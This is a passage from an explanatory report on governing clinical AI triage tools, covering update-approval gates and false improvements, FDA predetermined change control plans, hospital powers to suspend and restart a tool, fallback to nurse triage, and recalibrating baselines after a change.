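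Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which a clinician would act. With t = 0.2, one true positive offsets four false positives. False improvements made up 20.0% of the updates accepted by a simple rule that took any apparent gain, but none of the 1,199 updates accepted by BRIDGE.

The evidence that the clinical result generalizes is weak. All the simple rule's false improvements came from two health surveys, and the difference between the rules was not significant when Sunaryono treated each of the six data sources as one unit. A plainer method, which holds back some patients for a final test, also accepted no false improvements in these tasks, although it accepted fewer updates overall. The test patients came from the same datasets as the other patients, so the experiment didn't test whether a gain would last as the patient population changed.

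The accepted updates also created much more work, raising the number of patients flagged per 1,000 from 98 to 386. About 91 of the additional flags were true positives and 197 were false positives. Some of the gain in true positives came from moving a threshold that had never suited the clinical purpose.

A hospital would also need to choose its own values. With a limit of four false alarms per additional catch, BRIDGE would reject every lower threshold in the triage example, because each adds at least 12.6. The margin is also a problem because it requires a net gain equal to five true positives per 1,000 patients. In the older quarter, the triage tool misses about 11 patients per 1,000, so an update that only reduced misses would have to eliminate almost half of them.

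Sunaryono's other results suggest, as a rule of thumb, that small apparent gains are more likely to be false than large ones. Across five datasets, 38% to 64% of the updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with an apparent gain above two points.

A gate can also have outcomes between approval and rejection. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* describes AEGIS, a framework that researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute published in October 2026. AEGIS can approve an update, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm can prompt a closer look at the version already in use.

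### Change control plans

Even a well-tested update may have to wait for the regulator. US manufacturers generally have to file a new application when a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A predetermined change control plan lets them get some changes approved in advance. The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. A plan should contain:

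- A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The methods for developing, testing and introducing them.
- An assessment of their effects, including their risks.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing application. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The guidance covers all three routes to market: 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that the guidance sets out the labelling and quality-system obligations, and when a change still needs a new application.

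The maker of the invented triage tool might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if sensitivity had not fallen in either age group. Extending the tool to children would probably fall outside that plan. A plan is therefore most useful for problems the manufacturer foresaw, such as the gradual ageing of the patient population. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask whether the tool has a plan and what it covers, because this affects how long a repair will take.

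### Switching the tool off

Before anything goes wrong, a hospital needs to decide who can stop a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three powers: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to restart. In the invented department, any nurse could override a mark, and the senior doctor on duty could suspend the tool at any hour. Both the emergency doctor who owns the accuracy measures and the IT lead would have to approve a restart. Suspending should be easier than restarting, because a needless suspension usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous tool running overnight. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health systems now design the off switch before launch.

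Without the tool, the nurses would go back to a standard scale such as the Emergency Severity Index. They need regular practice with the scale, so the department could run a drill on one shift every few months. Nurses miss critically ill patients too, so the fair comparison is between the tool and the nurses who would replace it. If possible, the department should hide the tool's marks but keep the tool running in order to test a repair on current patients.

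If the fault may have harmed patients, the department also has to review past cases. It should find the date the fault began, run the affected patients' data through a corrected version of the tool, and have a doctor review those whose marks change from routine to urgent. It should tell the manufacturer immediately, since other hospitals may have the same fault, and report to the regulator where the law requires it.

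Few published cases follow a tool from an alarm to a repair. Ma and colleagues cite one, a suicide-risk model that researchers followed through 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients. Early results showed that its predicted risks were off, and recalibration corrected them. The London mammography team's threshold reset is another. Hospitals also stop using tools without evidence that accuracy has fallen. The University of Michigan stopped using one because its nurses were getting too many sepsis alerts. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes products that patients ignored or that Epic's own software had made redundant.

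Once a new version or threshold is in use, the old baseline no longer describes the tool. If the invented department adopted the "slightly lower" threshold but kept its old expected figures, the share marked urgent would be almost 3 percentage points above the expected figure every week. Sensitivity among older patients could fall from the new 80% back to 75% and still match the old baseline. The department needs new expected figures from the first day, and it can calculate them from the stored data on its baseline patients.
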